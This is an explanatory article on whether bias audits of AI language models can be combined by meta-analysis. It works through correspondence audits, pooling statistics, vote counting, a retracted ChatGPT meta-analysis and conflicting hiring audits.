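# Can Bias Audits of AI Models Be Combined into Reliable Conclusions?

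## What is a bias audit, and what does it mean to combine many of them?

A bias audit of an AI language model tests whether the model's outputs differ systematically between social groups, or favour one culture's values over those of others. A language model is a program that produces text in reply to a piece of text called the prompt. It learns from enormous collections of human writing, and the prejudices in that writing can carry over into its answers. *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues, 2024) defines social bias as unequal treatment or outcomes for different social groups, rooted in historical and structural inequalities of power. It separates harms of allocation, where one group gets fewer jobs or other opportunities, from harms of representation, such as stereotypes and slurs.

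Bias audits are easy to run, since one researcher with access to a model can send it tens of thousands of prompts. Hundreds of teams have done something similar, each with its own models, cases and wording, and their results often conflict. Medical researchers usually respond to many small, conflicting studies with meta-analysis, which statistically combines the results of several studies. Whether that can work for bias audits depends first on what a single audit does, and most follow one of two designs.

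### The correspondence audit

Suppose an employer interviews a larger share of White applicants than of Black applicants. The cause could be prejudice, or it could be something in the applications that the employer sees and the researcher does not. A correspondence audit rules out the second explanation by design. The researcher sends decision makers fictitious applications that are alike except for a signal of group membership, usually a name, and counts the replies.

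British researchers were using the method by 1970. *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), its best-known application, reports Bertrand and Mullainathan's field experiment on employers in Boston and Chicago. They took real résumés from job sites, removed the names and contact details, and swapped schools and past employers between the two cities so that no real person could be recognised. They then chose the names most distinctive of each race from the birth certificates of babies born in Massachusetts between 1974 and 1979. To check these choices, they asked people in public places in Chicago which race each name suggested, and dropped names that too few people linked to the intended race. Maurice and Jerome, for example, were distinctively African-American on the certificates, but many people did not identify them as such.

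Between July 2001 and May 2002, the two economists answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements, typically with two stronger and two weaker résumés each. They randomly assigned a White-sounding name to one résumé of each quality and an African-American-sounding name to the other. Of the 2,435 résumés with White-sounding names, 9.65% received an invitation to interview, compared with 6.45% of the 2,435 with African-American-sounding names. This is a gap of 3.20 percentage points, or about 50% more callbacks for White-sounding names. Employers treated the two groups alike for about 88% of advertisements, nearly always by calling nobody. They favoured White applicants for 8.4% of advertisements and African-American applicants for 3.5%.

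The experiment measured the effect of a name, which some employers may not have noticed or associated with race. It also recorded only invitations to interview, so it did not measure effects on hiring or wages.

To audit a language model for hiring bias, a researcher asks it to evaluate applicants as an employer would. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), Gaebler, Goel and colleagues used 801 real applications for teaching posts in a Texas school district. They made eight versions of each application, one for every combination of four races and two genders, by changing names, titles and pronouns and deleting other clues, such as a mention of a husband. To check that the changes worked, they asked the models to state the applicant's race and gender, and the answers usually matched the intended group more than 90% of the time. Then they asked eight models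 for a hiring recommendation from 1 to 5 and compared the average ratings.

Other audits use the same design with a different task. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) gave fourteen models 24,024 pairs of invented candidates for real job postings and asked for a yes or no on each candidate. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) gave models the same medical cases under eight patient identities and compared the pain ratings and opioid decisions.

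Language models complicate an audit because they usually choose their words partly at random and can answer the same prompt differently the second time. Gao and colleagues set the randomness to its minimum. Young and Matthews compared patients using the same random starting point, and also measured how often an answer changed when the prompt stayed the same. A difference between patients means little if it is no larger than the variation between repeated answers to the same prompt.

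A name-based audit can also miss bias, because a model that ignored names would show no gap even if it inferred race or gender from the rest of an application. Gaebler and colleagues found that models could make such inferences accurately even after the researchers removed names and pronouns.

### The values-survey audit

A values-survey audit puts questions from human surveys to a model and compares its answers with those of national populations. Many of these audits use the World Values Survey, an international survey about religion, politics, family and trust. Its seventh round collected answers from 93,728 people in 64 countries between 2017 and 2022, according to *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026). *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026) notes that other audits use the cultural dimensions of the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede.

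A widely copied version comes from Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, who audited five versions of OpenAI's GPT. They proceeded as follows:

1. They took the ten questions behind the Inglehart-Welzel cultural map, a chart of the world's countries by their values. The questions cover matters such as happiness, trust in other people, the importance of God and whether abortion is justifiable.
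2. They rebuilt the map from 393,536 survey responses, using a method that condenses many related answers into a few axes. One axis runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which include tolerance of diversity. The other runs from traditional to secular values. Together the two axes capture 39% of the variation in people's answers.
3. They told each model to respond as "an average human being" and asked it the ten questions. For all but the oldest model they repeated this with nine other descriptions, such as "a typical person" or "a world citizen".
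4. They ran the model's answers through the same calculation as the human ones and averaged the results over the wordings, which gave the model a single point on the map.
5. They measured the straight-line distance from that point to each of 107 countries and territories.

In a second run, they told the models to answer as someone born and living in a particular country, and measured the distances again. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) later applied the method to twelve models in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, using thirty wordings in three tones.

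The outcome is a distance in map units, which nobody can convert into callbacks. The distance is never negative, so a figure of 2 units from Jordan does not show in which direction the model differs. Not all values-survey audits use the map. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) tabulates 25 studies that gave standardised surveys to models, and lists ten different ways of comparing the answers with human data. Correspondence audits are easier to put into numbers, so the arithmetic below uses them.

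### One audit in numbers

In a hypothetical audit, a researcher submits 1,000 matched pairs of applications to a model. Each pair has one application from group A and one from group B, and the model accepts or rejects each application.

| | B accepted | B rejected |
|---|---|---|
| **A accepted** | 300 pairs | 60 pairs |
| **A rejected** | 40 pairs | 600 pairs |

The model accepts 360 applicants from group A and 340 from group B, or 36% against 34%. The gap is 2.0 points in favour of A. The 300 pairs in which both succeed add equally to the two rates and cancel out, so the gap depends only on the pairs that split:

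gap = (60 − 40) / 1,000 = 0.02 = 2.0 points

A second batch of 1,000 pairs would give a slightly different figure. The standard error measures how large that random error is likely to be. To find it, score each pair +1 if only A succeeds, −1 if only B succeeds and 0 otherwise. The average score is the gap, 0.02. The average squared score is 100/1,000, or 0.1, since only the split pairs count. Subtracting the square of the average gives the variance of the scores, and the standard error follows:

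standard error = √(0.1 − 0.02²) / √1,000 ≈ 0.010 = 1.0 point

The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs, so halving it takes four times as many pairs. The usual 95% confidence interval is the gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which here runs from about 0.04 to 3.96 points in favour of A.

That interval just excludes zero, so one analyst might report a significant bias. Another might use McNemar's test, as Gao and colleagues do for their pairs. It compares the two kinds of split pair and gives (|60 − 40| − 1)² / (60 + 40) = 3.61, just short of the 3.84 conventionally required for significance. Vote counting, which tallies how many studies found an effect, would therefore count this audit as finding an effect under the first analysis but not the second. A meta-analysis needs the gap and its standard error, which are the same either way.

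They are also easy to lose. If the researcher published only the two acceptance rates, a reader who treated them as separate samples of 1,000 would calculate a standard error of 2.1 points, about twice the correct figure. A researcher can also make the standard error too small by treating related observations as independent. Gao and colleagues drew four pairs from each job posting, so they also computed their intervals by resampling whole postings. The same problem arises when several audits share a model or a list of names, and combining them then requires special methods.

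### Putting results on one scale

To pool audits, researchers first convert each result to an effect size, a number that can be compared across studies, such as a gap in percentage points. Audits report their results on different scales. Gaebler and colleagues report differences in standard deviations of the ratings, while VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025) describes an experiment in which résumés were scored from 0 to 100. Audits also differ in what a positive number means. In Gao and colleagues' race results it means that the model favours White applicants, while in Gaebler and colleagues' results it means that the model favours minority applicants. Unless researchers reverse the signs in one of these studies before pooling them, findings that agree will cancel out.

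Percentage points also don't show how large a difference is relative to the starting rate. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, a difference of 3.20 points raised a callback rate of 6.45% by about half. The same difference would raise a rate of 60% by about 5%. Ratios tend to be more consistent from one study to the next, so Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026) advise against pooling differences in percentage points without a clear reason to expect them to be stable. *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, where they give this advice, is a chapter of the handbook of Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. The examples here use percentage points because the arithmetic is easier to follow.

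### How pooling works

Most meta-analyses are weighted averages. Under inverse-variance weighting, each study's weight is 1 divided by the square of its standard error:

pooled mean = Σ(weight × effect) / Σ(weight), with weight = 1 / SE²

An audit with a standard error of 0.5 points gets a weight of 4, and one with a standard error of 1.0 gets a weight of 1. The standard error of the pooled mean is 1 divided by the square root of the sum of the weights, so it shrinks with every audit added.

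A fixed-effect model uses these weights unchanged and normally assumes that every study estimates the same true effect, so that results differ only by chance. A random-effects model assumes that the true effects vary around an average in a bell-shaped distribution, whose standard deviation is tau (τ). Each weight then becomes 1/(SE² + τ²). When tau is much larger than the standard errors, small studies count for nearly as much as large ones.

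How does an analyst know whether the true effects differ? A statistic called Q adds up the squared distances of the studies from the fixed-effect mean, each multiplied by its weight:

Q = Σ weight × (effect − pooled mean)²

If the studies' results differed only by chance, Q would on average equal the number of studies minus one. I-squared is the excess over that number as a percentage of Q. It is the percentage of the observed variation that reflects real differences, or heterogeneity, and is set to zero when there is no excess.

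Suppose three audits of the same kind, with about 4,000 pairs each, find gaps of +2, 0 and −2 points, where a positive gap favours group A. Each gap has a standard error of 0.5 points.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of each audit | 1 / 0.5² | 4 |
| Pooled mean | (4 × 2 + 4 × 0 − 4 × 2) / 12 | 0 |
| Q | 4 × 2² + 4 × 0² + 4 × 2² | 32 |
| I-squared | (32 − 2) / 32 | about 94% |
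| Tau | √(4 − 0.25) | about 1.9 points |

The calculation in the last row works because the audits are equally precise. The three gaps have a variance of 4. Random error accounts for 0.5² = 0.25 of it, which leaves 3.75 as the estimate of tau squared. With unequal standard errors, the calculation is longer but the idea is the same.

A fixed-effect analysis of these audits gives a mean of zero, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.6 to +0.6 points. This narrow interval does not show that there is no bias, because the first audit found a gap four standard errors above zero and the third found one four standard errors below. If all three had been estimating the same gap, a Q of 32 or more would occur about once in nine million attempts. A mean of zero can result from two real and opposite effects, with one model or task favouring A and another favouring B, and it would not describe the bias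 that applicants to either one face.

### What the average leaves out

A random-effects analysis of the same audits widens the confidence interval to about −2.3 to +2.3 points, but that interval still describes only the uncertainty about the average gap. It narrows as more studies are added, however much the true effects differ. If there were thirty such audits, ten at each of the three gaps, the average would be zero, with a confidence interval from −0.6 to +0.6, even though two-thirds of the audits found a gap of 2 points in one direction or the other.

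I-squared is a proportion, so it gives no information on how widely the effects range, as *Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis* stresses. Three audits with gaps of +0.4, 0 and −0.4 points and standard errors of 0.1 would also have an I-squared of 94%, though few people would lose a job because of differences that small. Audits of language models are prone to high I-squared values like this because prompts are cheap and a very large audit has a tiny standard error. Tau is more useful because it is in percentage points.

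The prediction interval turns tau into a range, the one in which the true effect of a new, comparable study should fall. Julian Higgins and his co-authors proposed it in 2009, in *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*. In the version that Deeks and colleagues give, it is:

pooled mean ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

SE is now the standard error of the pooled mean, and t is a multiplier that is larger when there are fewer studies. For the thirty audits, the 95% prediction interval runs from −3.3 to +3.3 points. A new audit of the same kind could therefore plausibly find a clear advantage for either group, which the confidence interval did not show.

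The method works poorly with only three audits. The formula gives a range of −9.7 to +9.7 points, far wider than anything the audits observed, because three results are too few to estimate the spread well. An older variant of the multiplier, from *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?*, widens the range to almost 29 points either side of zero. Deeks and colleagues encourage using prediction intervals when there are about five or more studies, and warn that the intervals depend heavily on the assumption of a bell-shaped distribution.

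### What a reliable conclusion would require

Deeks and colleagues allow pooling only where studies are similar enough for the combined result to be meaningful, and they warn that quoting an average may mislead when results point in opposite directions. They do accept combining different kinds of studies if the question is broad enough to cover them all. For bias audits, that means defining the quantity to be estimated before collecting the studies. "The bias of AI" is too vague to estimate, but two audits can both measure the gap in yes-or-no interview decisions between otherwise identical applicants with White-sounding and Black-sounding names.

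The models and uses need the same treatment. A prediction interval applies to a new study only if that study is "sufficiently similar" to the old ones, as Higgins and his co-authors put it. An interval computed from audits of résumé screening by 2024 models may apply to another such audit, but it offers no assurance about a hospital's triage tool or about résumé screening by a model released two years later.

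In the first of their two studies, Young and Matthews detected no difference between patient groups in opioid decisions, but their data could not exclude differences of about 20 percentage points, and they say that this is not proof of equal treatment. Anyone reporting a pooled estimate should be as open about its uncertainty. If the range for a new model or use includes sizeable gaps in favour of either group, an employer cannot tell from the average which gap to expect.

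## What have reviews of these audits concluded so far?

Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, reviewed research on demographic bias in language models used for medical tasks. They searched five databases for peer-reviewed studies published between January 2018 and July 2024, found 863 articles and kept 24. By their count, 22 of the 24 found bias. Fifteen of the 16 studies that examined gender found bias, as did 10 of the 11 that examined race or ethnicity.

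Omar and colleagues did not calculate an average effect, because the studies they reviewed were too different. One study compared the words that GPT-3.5 used in recommendation letters for men and for women. Another compared the reading level of radiology reports that GPT models had simplified for patients of different races. A third found that GPT-3.5 predicted a death rate of 56.54% for White patients and up to 62.25% for Black patients. These results have no common scale, so the reviewers wrote a narrative synthesis, which describes the studies in words and groups them by type of bias.

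The review's counts are hard to match with its descriptions of the studies. It describes three studies (of emotion recognition, the tone of healthcare texts and diagnostic accuracy) as finding no bias, and a fourth, on translations for Hispanic patients, as finding minimal bias. That leaves 20 studies with bias, not the 22 reported. Of the 11 studies on race, three found no significant racial bias, which leaves at most 8 rather than the 10 reported. One of those 8 used a language model to extract seizure outcomes from patient records. It found little bias in the model but worse outcomes among patients with public insurance, which looks like a finding about patients rather than the model.

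The studies also varied in quality, but counting them gives each the same weight. Only 8 of the 24 met all the applicable criteria on the checklists that Omar and colleagues used, and 7 failed or were unclear on how they dealt with confounding factors.

### Why counting studies is not enough

Even an accurate count of the studies that reported bias leaves out the size of the effect, since a gap of 0.2 percentage points and a gap of 20 points both count once. It can also leave out the direction. If one study finds that a model favours women and another finds that it favours men, both count as finding gender bias.

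Vote counting is also a poor guide to whether an effect exists. Suppose thirty audits each use 250 matched pairs of applications, and the true gap is always 2 points in favour of group A. If pairs split as often as in the worked example above, each audit has a standard error of about 2 points, so it finds a significant gap in A's favour only if chance pushes its result to nearly double the true gap. About 17% of such audits find a significant gap, or five of the thirty. A reviewer who counted results would report that 25 of the 30 audits found no bias, while pooling them would typically give an estimate close to 2 points with a standard error of about 0.4, which is very strong evidence of a gap. Running more audits of the same size would not make vote counting more reliable, because the share that reach significance would stay at about 17%.

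In very large audits, by contrast, a gap can be statistically significant even though it may matter little. With a million pairs, the standard error falls to about 0.03 points, so a gap of 0.1 points is significant.

Research on human employers shows that pooling experiments can reveal the size of discrimination, which can't be worked out from the number of experiments that found it. In *Computer says 'no'*, Lippens (2023) cites a meta-analysis he wrote with two colleagues, covering hiring experiments from around the world. It found that applicants from ethnic, racial or national minorities received, on average, 29% fewer positive responses than majority applicants. The gap ranged from 8% for Hispanic applicants to 41% for Arab applicants.

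### Eight audits that disagree

Lukk (2026), in *FairFund-Bench*, lists eight earlier audits of how language models make decisions about people, and codes each by the direction of its findings. Two found that models favoured historically marginalised groups. One was by Gaebler and colleagues, and the other was by Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*. Lukk codes four as finding that models favoured advantaged groups:

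- An, Acquaye and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions*;
- Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2024), in *What's in a Name?*;
- the audit by Lippens;
- a 2024 audit of GPT-3.5 by Armstrong and colleagues.

The last two, by Nghiem and colleagues in 2024 and by Jiafu An and colleagues in 2025, had mixed results.

| Audit | Format | Cases per prompt | Models | Groups favoured, as coded by Lukk |
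|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaebler and colleagues | Rating | One | 11 | Marginalised |
| Tamkin and colleagues | Yes or no | One | 1 | Marginalised |
| An and colleagues | Yes or no | One | 5 | Advantaged |
| Salinas and colleagues | Rating | One | 6 | Advantaged |
| Lippens | Rating | One | 1 | Advantaged |
| Armstrong and colleagues | Rating | One | 1 | Advantaged |
| Jiafu An and colleagues | Rating | Several | 5 | Mixed |
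| Nghiem and colleagues | Both | One and several | 2 | Mixed |

In a vote count, four audits found bias against marginalised groups, two found bias in their favour and two had no clear direction. This is weak evidence of any general tendency, because if each of the six audits with a clear direction were equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as four to two would occur about 69% of the time.

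The result also depends on whether the reviewer counts audits or models. The four audits coded as showing bias in favour of advantaged groups cover 13 models, and the two on the other side cover 12, so counting models gives almost a tie. (Lukk counts eleven models for Gaebler and colleagues, whose first version covered eight.) The two totals also overlap, because all four audits in the first group tested GPT-3.5, and so did Gaebler and colleagues.

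Classifying the direction of a study's result also takes judgement, and researchers can disagree. Gaebler and colleagues cite a 2023 audit by Veldanda and colleagues as finding disparities in the opposite direction to those in their own study. Salinas and colleagues describe the same audit as finding no evidence of racial or gender bias.

### Checking the entries

The entry for An and colleagues is the most doubtful. They asked five models to write emails telling job applicants the outcome of their applications, but the prompts didn't specify whether the applicant had been accepted or rejected. They varied the job, the applicant's qualifications and the prompt's wording, and used 300 first names typical of White, Black or Hispanic men and women. A simple classifier sorted more than two million emails into acceptances and rejections.

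An and colleagues conclude that models tend to favour White applicants and treat Hispanic men worst, but that the pattern varies with the prompt. The table below averages the acceptance rates they report for seven job settings, the only comparison that covers all five models. The gaps are in percentage points, and a positive gap means a higher acceptance rate for White applicants in the first two columns and for men in the third.

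| Model | White minus Black | White minus Hispanic | Men minus women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7b | −0.9 | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| Llama2-7b | −0.8 | +0.8 | −0.6 |
| Llama2-13b | +1.6 | +2.8 | −0.4 |
| Llama2-70b | −1.0 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | +0.4 | −0.2 | −2.3 |

The smallest of these gaps could easily be due to chance. Still, three of the five models accepted Black applicants more often than White ones, and all five accepted women at least slightly more often than men. The disadvantage for Hispanic applicants is clearer in the three models that An and colleagues tested on all 41 job settings, ranging from 0.1 to 2.3 points. These results would be better described as mixed than marked with a single minus sign.

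Tamkin and colleagues' audit fits its code better, with two exceptions. They used a language model to help write 70 questions about decisions, such as whether to approve a loan or make a job offer, and put them to Claude 2.0, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. When they stated each person's age, race and gender outright, the model favoured women, non-binary people and people who were not White. However, it was less favourable to people over 60, who also often face discrimination. And when they signalled race and gender through names, as most correspondence audits do, the effects were much smaller, and the one for Black people was no longer statistically significant.

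The entry for Gaebler and colleagues is accurate. Most of the models rated women and minority candidates moderately higher, although Mistral's models showed smaller racial differences. The pattern held in several checks on GPT-3.5, including one in which the researchers replaced the diverse Texas school district with a mostly White one in West Virginia. But they also found that the direction of a difference can depend on the rating an employer requires. Before changing any names, they converted GPT-3.5's ratings of the real applicants into passes and fails. Black and Hispanic applicants passed more often than White applicants when a pass required a 5, but less often when it required a 4. When it required only a 3, there was almost no difference. These estimates were imprecise, and the real applicants may have differed in their qualifications, but a reviewer could have recorded three different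 votes from the same ratings.

Salinas and colleagues' findings match their code, but few of their questions concern the decisions that the other audits studied. They asked, for example, how much to offer for a bicycle, who would win a chess match and what starting salary to offer a lawyer. Across 42 prompts, names associated with White men generally got the best outcomes, and names associated with Black women the worst. When the prompt included a relevant number, such as the person's previous salary, the differences disappeared in most scenarios. These findings and Gaebler and colleagues' could therefore both be correct for the same model, since recommending whether to hire an applicant with a full résumé is a different task from suggesting how much to offer a stranger for a bicycle.

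Lippens gave GPT-3.5 1,920 job advertisements from Flanders, each with 18 CVs that differed only in the name, and asked it to score each CV from 1 to 100. The names signalled nine ethnic identities and two genders. He found more ethnic than gender discrimination. The ethnic discrimination occurred mainly in jobs with good conditions or demanding language requirements, and the gender bias appeared in jobs that were unusual for the applicant's gender. A review that gives the whole audit a single code leaves out these conditions.

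The two mixed audits each reported conflicting results. According to Lukk, Nghiem and colleagues found that models preferred female names when choosing among several candidates, but gave women lower salaries than equally qualified men when considering one candidate at a time. Jiafu An and colleagues found that models favoured women but disfavoured Black men. Lukk attributes much of the disagreement between audits to differences in format, such as whether models consider candidates together or one at a time, and reproduces the disagreement in an experiment with 14 models.

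### A meta-analysis that a journal retracted

Neither Omar and colleagues nor Lukk calculated an average effect across the earlier studies. Researchers have done so for other questions about AI. In 2025, Jin Wang and Wenxiang Fan published a meta-analysis, since retracted, of 51 studies of ChatGPT in education. They reported that ChatGPT improved learning performance by 0.867 standard deviations, a large effect, and recommended using it widely across school grades.

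Critics soon challenged the result. *Substantial Errors Invalidate the Conclusion from Wang and Fan (2025)* reported many errors in the data taken from the original studies and called on the editors to consider retraction. *Adjusting for Publication Bias Reveals No Evidence for the Effect of ChatGPT* found that adjusting for selective publication greatly reduced the estimated benefits. The journal retracted Wang and Fan's paper on April 22, 2026. Its notice, quoted in GovTech's *Science Journal Retracts Oft-Cited Paper on Positive Impact of ChatGPT*, said that discrepancies "undermine the confidence the editor can place in the validity of the analysis".

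For *Color Me Confounded*, Lawson, Martella and colleagues (2026) went back to the original studies. Among the 51 articles, they found a duplicate, a retracted article, one that did not compare an experimental group with a control group, and one that was itself a meta-analysis. Including these articles distorts the result directly. A duplicate gives one experiment twice the weight it should have, and a meta-analysis may bring in experiments already on the list.

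They also asked whether each study had isolated the effect of ChatGPT. A fair comparison would give both groups of students similar teaching methods, similar practice for the test and the same amount of time. Of the 46 comparisons they analysed, only 3 clearly met all three conditions, 17 clearly broke at least one, and 26 did not include enough information to tell. In eight comparisons, students in the ChatGPT group could use it during the final test, so their scores did not show what they had learned.

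If students who use ChatGPT also get help that other students don't, a meta-analysis cannot separate the effect of the tool from the effect of the help. Including more studies with the same flaw only makes the misleading result look more precise. The same would be true of bias audits that changed more about an applicant than the name.

Other meta-analyses have similar problems to the retracted paper. Lawson and colleagues also examined a meta-analysis of 62 ChatGPT studies by Deng and colleagues, and found that only 6 of its 63 comparisons clearly met all three conditions. In *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning*, František Bartoš and his co-authors analysed 1,840 effect sizes from 67 meta-analyses and found severe publication bias and extreme differences between studies. Ben Williamson, an education researcher, describes another review in NEPC's *The Problem With Evidence Production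 on AI in Education*. The review concluded that none of the meta-analyses it examined coherently defined what they were measuring.

### A more cautious meta-analysis

Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, asked whether language models are better than humans at persuading people. They included only experiments that compared the two directly, used separate groups of participants and reported enough statistics to calculate an effect size. They read 49 articles in full and rejected 38 because of their methods. They excluded four more that lacked necessary figures, after requesting the figures and not getting enough information. The remaining seven studies had 17,422 participants and provided 12 effect sizes.

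The pooled difference in persuasiveness between models and humans was 0.02 standard deviations in favour of the models, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.048 to +0.093. I-squared was 76%, so most of the variation between results reflected real differences. Hölbling and colleagues therefore wrote that there was no consistent difference, and that whether models or humans are more persuasive probably depends on the setting.

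Figures from Hölbling and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how much the true effect varies between experiments. If the 12 effect sizes were equally precise, the standard deviation of the true effects (tau) would be about 0.11, and the 95% prediction interval would run from about −0.23 to +0.27. A new experiment could therefore plausibly favour either humans or models by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Hölbling and colleagues do not report this interval, and they wrongly describe their confidence interval as showing the expected range of true effects.

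Hölbling and colleagues then tested whether the differences between studies could be explained by the model family, the topic, or whether participants read a single message or had a conversation. None of the three had a significant effect on its own. When tested together, they seemed to explain 82% of the variation between studies, and several became significant. The comparison between older and newer GPT models also changed direction. But the combined analysis estimated six numbers from 12 results, and they warn that with so few results, a statistical model can fit the quirks of individual studies. Anyone trying to explain the conflict between eight bias audits by format, model and task would face the same problem.

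This meta-analysis reports seven single-message experiments and five conversations in one place, but eight and four in another. Its data and code are public, so other researchers can check whether this inconsistency affects the results.

Both teams pooled studies that differed widely. Hölbling and colleagues were more careful because they asked a narrow question, excluded studies that could not answer it, and did not assume the average applied to every setting. Wang and Fan combined comparisons that often could not isolate the effect of ChatGPT, then made a recommendation for schools in general.

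Similarly strict rules would leave little to pool from Lukk's eight audits. For example, a review of how names affect a model's assessment of one job applicant at a time would exclude most of Tamkin and colleagues' decisions, all of Salinas and colleagues' scenarios outside hiring, and the audits that showed models several candidates at once. The remaining audits would still have different outcomes, including ratings on two scales, starting salaries, and decisions to accept or reject.

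## Do the audits measure the same thing?

Researchers use the word "bias" for at least four different quantities:

- **Unequal decisions.** The model recommends a job, a loan or a treatment more often for one group than for another.
- **Stereotyped associations.** Asked to pair words, the model links a group with a trait, such as men with science.
- **Differences in generated text.** The model writes about one group in a different tone, or includes different facts.
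- **Distance from a population's values.** The model's answers to survey questions differ from those of a country's people.

Audits also differ in whose treatment they examine. Most test how a model judges or describes a third person, but a model may also treat some of its own users differently from others. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two users who ask for help negotiating a salary, one of whom gets assertive tactics while the other gets hedged suggestions. An audit of résumé screening would miss this difference, and the paper argues that a score on one type of test cannot substitute for a score on the other.

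Complaints about loose definitions predate today's chatbots. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 146 papers on bias in language technology. It found that their motivations were often vague and inconsistent, and lacked normative reasoning, meaning an explanation of what is wrong with the behaviour. Some papers were about stereotyping, some about the distribution of jobs or money, and others about systems that worked less well for certain groups.

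Definitions of bias still vary. *On The Conceptualization and Societal Impact of Cross-Cultural Bias* (Bhandari, 2025) reviewed 20 papers from 2025 and judged that 15 defined bias concretely and 9 gave clear normative reasoning. In one of the reviewed papers, cultural bias meant lower interview scores for Indian job seekers than for British ones. In another it meant lower accuracy on images from East Asia than on Western images, and in a third it meant favouring one culture's perspective on questions from the World Values Survey. Bhandari stopped collecting papers once there were enough to analyse, so the counts are only a rough guide to the field.

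### Does one kind of bias predict another?

The differences in definition would matter less if models that discriminate in decisions also wrote biased text and made stereotyped associations. In *Discrimination by LLMs*, Huijzer and Chen (2025) tested decisions and text on the same material. They adapted the 70 decision questions from Tamkin and colleagues' audit, translated them into Dutch, and gave both versions to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. When the prompt explicitly stated a person's background, both models were more likely to say yes to African-American people than to European-American people, in both languages.

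Huijzer and Chen then had the models summarise the same requests. They masked the words that revealed the person's group and asked the yes-or-no question again, using only the summary. If a model had left out favourable facts about one group, that group's odds of a yes should have fallen, but they hardly changed. For GPT-4o in English, an African-American background multiplied the odds of a yes by about 1.39 in the decision test and about 1.00 in the summary test. The one significant difference, for age in GPT-3.5's English summaries, could be due to chance because the study made many comparisons.

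Other summaries do differ between groups. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) used the care records of 617 older people in London, with a male and a female version of each. Llama 3's summaries showed no significant gender differences in tone, topics or individual words. Google's Gemma used more words about physical and mental health for men. It described one man as having "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", but the woman with the same record as having "health complications".

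Rickman warns that such summaries could lead care managers to underestimate women's needs, but does not test whether they change care decisions. Huijzer and Chen's test could miss differences in wording that don't affect a yes-or-no answer. Neither study shows that a model that writes fair summaries also makes fair decisions, or vice versa.

The evidence on associations is more mixed. *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4 looked almost unbiased on three established tests. On one, it correctly answered 98% of ambiguous questions by saying there was not enough information. But when the researchers asked it to label eight pleasant and eight unpleasant words "black" or "white", it labelled every pleasant word "white" and every unpleasant word "black". Across eight models, they found biased associations for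 19 of 21 stereotypes.

Bai and colleagues also found biased decisions for 19 of the 21 when models had to compare two people, for example by suggesting which candidate should apply for an executive job and which for a secretarial one. These decisions correlated with the models' associations. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* (Jia, Wen and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that stronger associations predicted discriminatory choices in medical tasks across ten models. This is evidence of a link, but Bai and colleagues had designed each decision task to match one of their association tests. On 70 ordinary yes-or-no decisions, GPT-4 showed minimal differences between groups despite its strong associations.

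Some association tests don't depend on the model's answers. In *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, Lee and Lai (2025) studied five models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They gave each model a name to sort and a rule, such as "always categorize men as related to career". Then they reversed the rule and compared how many tokens (small pieces of text) the model used to reason in each case. OpenAI's o3-mini used 53% more tokens on average when the rule went against the stereotype. Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed the opposite pattern on all six tests of race and gender.

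A model can reason for longer before placing "Steve" under "family" and still follow the rule, so this kind of bias need not affect the answer a user receives. The results also depend on how researchers treat refusals. Lee and Lai left refusals out of their main analysis, and including them increased o3-mini's measured racial bias.

Short tests can also be a poor guide to longer writing. *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) compared three short tests of gender and occupation with three realistic tasks: writing bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary users and exercises for people learning English. Of the three sizes of Llama 2 tested, the middle one was the least biased on every short test. On the realistic tasks, it was the least biased in only two of nine comparisons, when picking a size at random would be right in about three. The realistic tasks also gave conflicting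 results. The study covered only a few older models and one type of stereotype, but it gives a reason not to treat a short test as a substitute for testing the model's intended use.

### Which results can share a scale?

Decisions are the easiest results to compare. If an audit reports the acceptance rate for each group, an analyst can calculate the gap in percentage points or the odds ratio. The odds of acceptance are the acceptance rate divided by the rejection rate, and the odds ratio is one group's odds divided by the other's. In the table below, a positive gap and an odds ratio above 1 both favour group A.

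| Group B accepted | Group A accepted | Gap | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | +5 points | (0.15/0.85) / (0.10/0.90) ≈ 1.59 |
| 50% | 55% | +5 points | (0.55/0.45) / (0.50/0.50) ≈ 1.22 |

The two audits found the same gap in percentage points but different odds ratios. Audits can also find the same odds ratio but different gaps. An odds ratio of 1.5 is a gap of about 4 points if group B's rate is 10%, and 10 points if it is 50%. An analyst therefore can't convert one measure into the other without knowing the underlying rates.

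A review could accurately report any of three very different figures from the same audit. When Huijzer and Chen stated people's backgrounds in Dutch, GPT-4o's average probability of saying yes was 3.7 percentage points higher for African-American people than for European-American people. But for 60 of the 70 requests, the probability of a yes was close to 0% or 100%, which left little room for a gap. On the other ten, the gap was 19.5 points. Their statistical model of all 70 requests gives an odds ratio of about 1.5.

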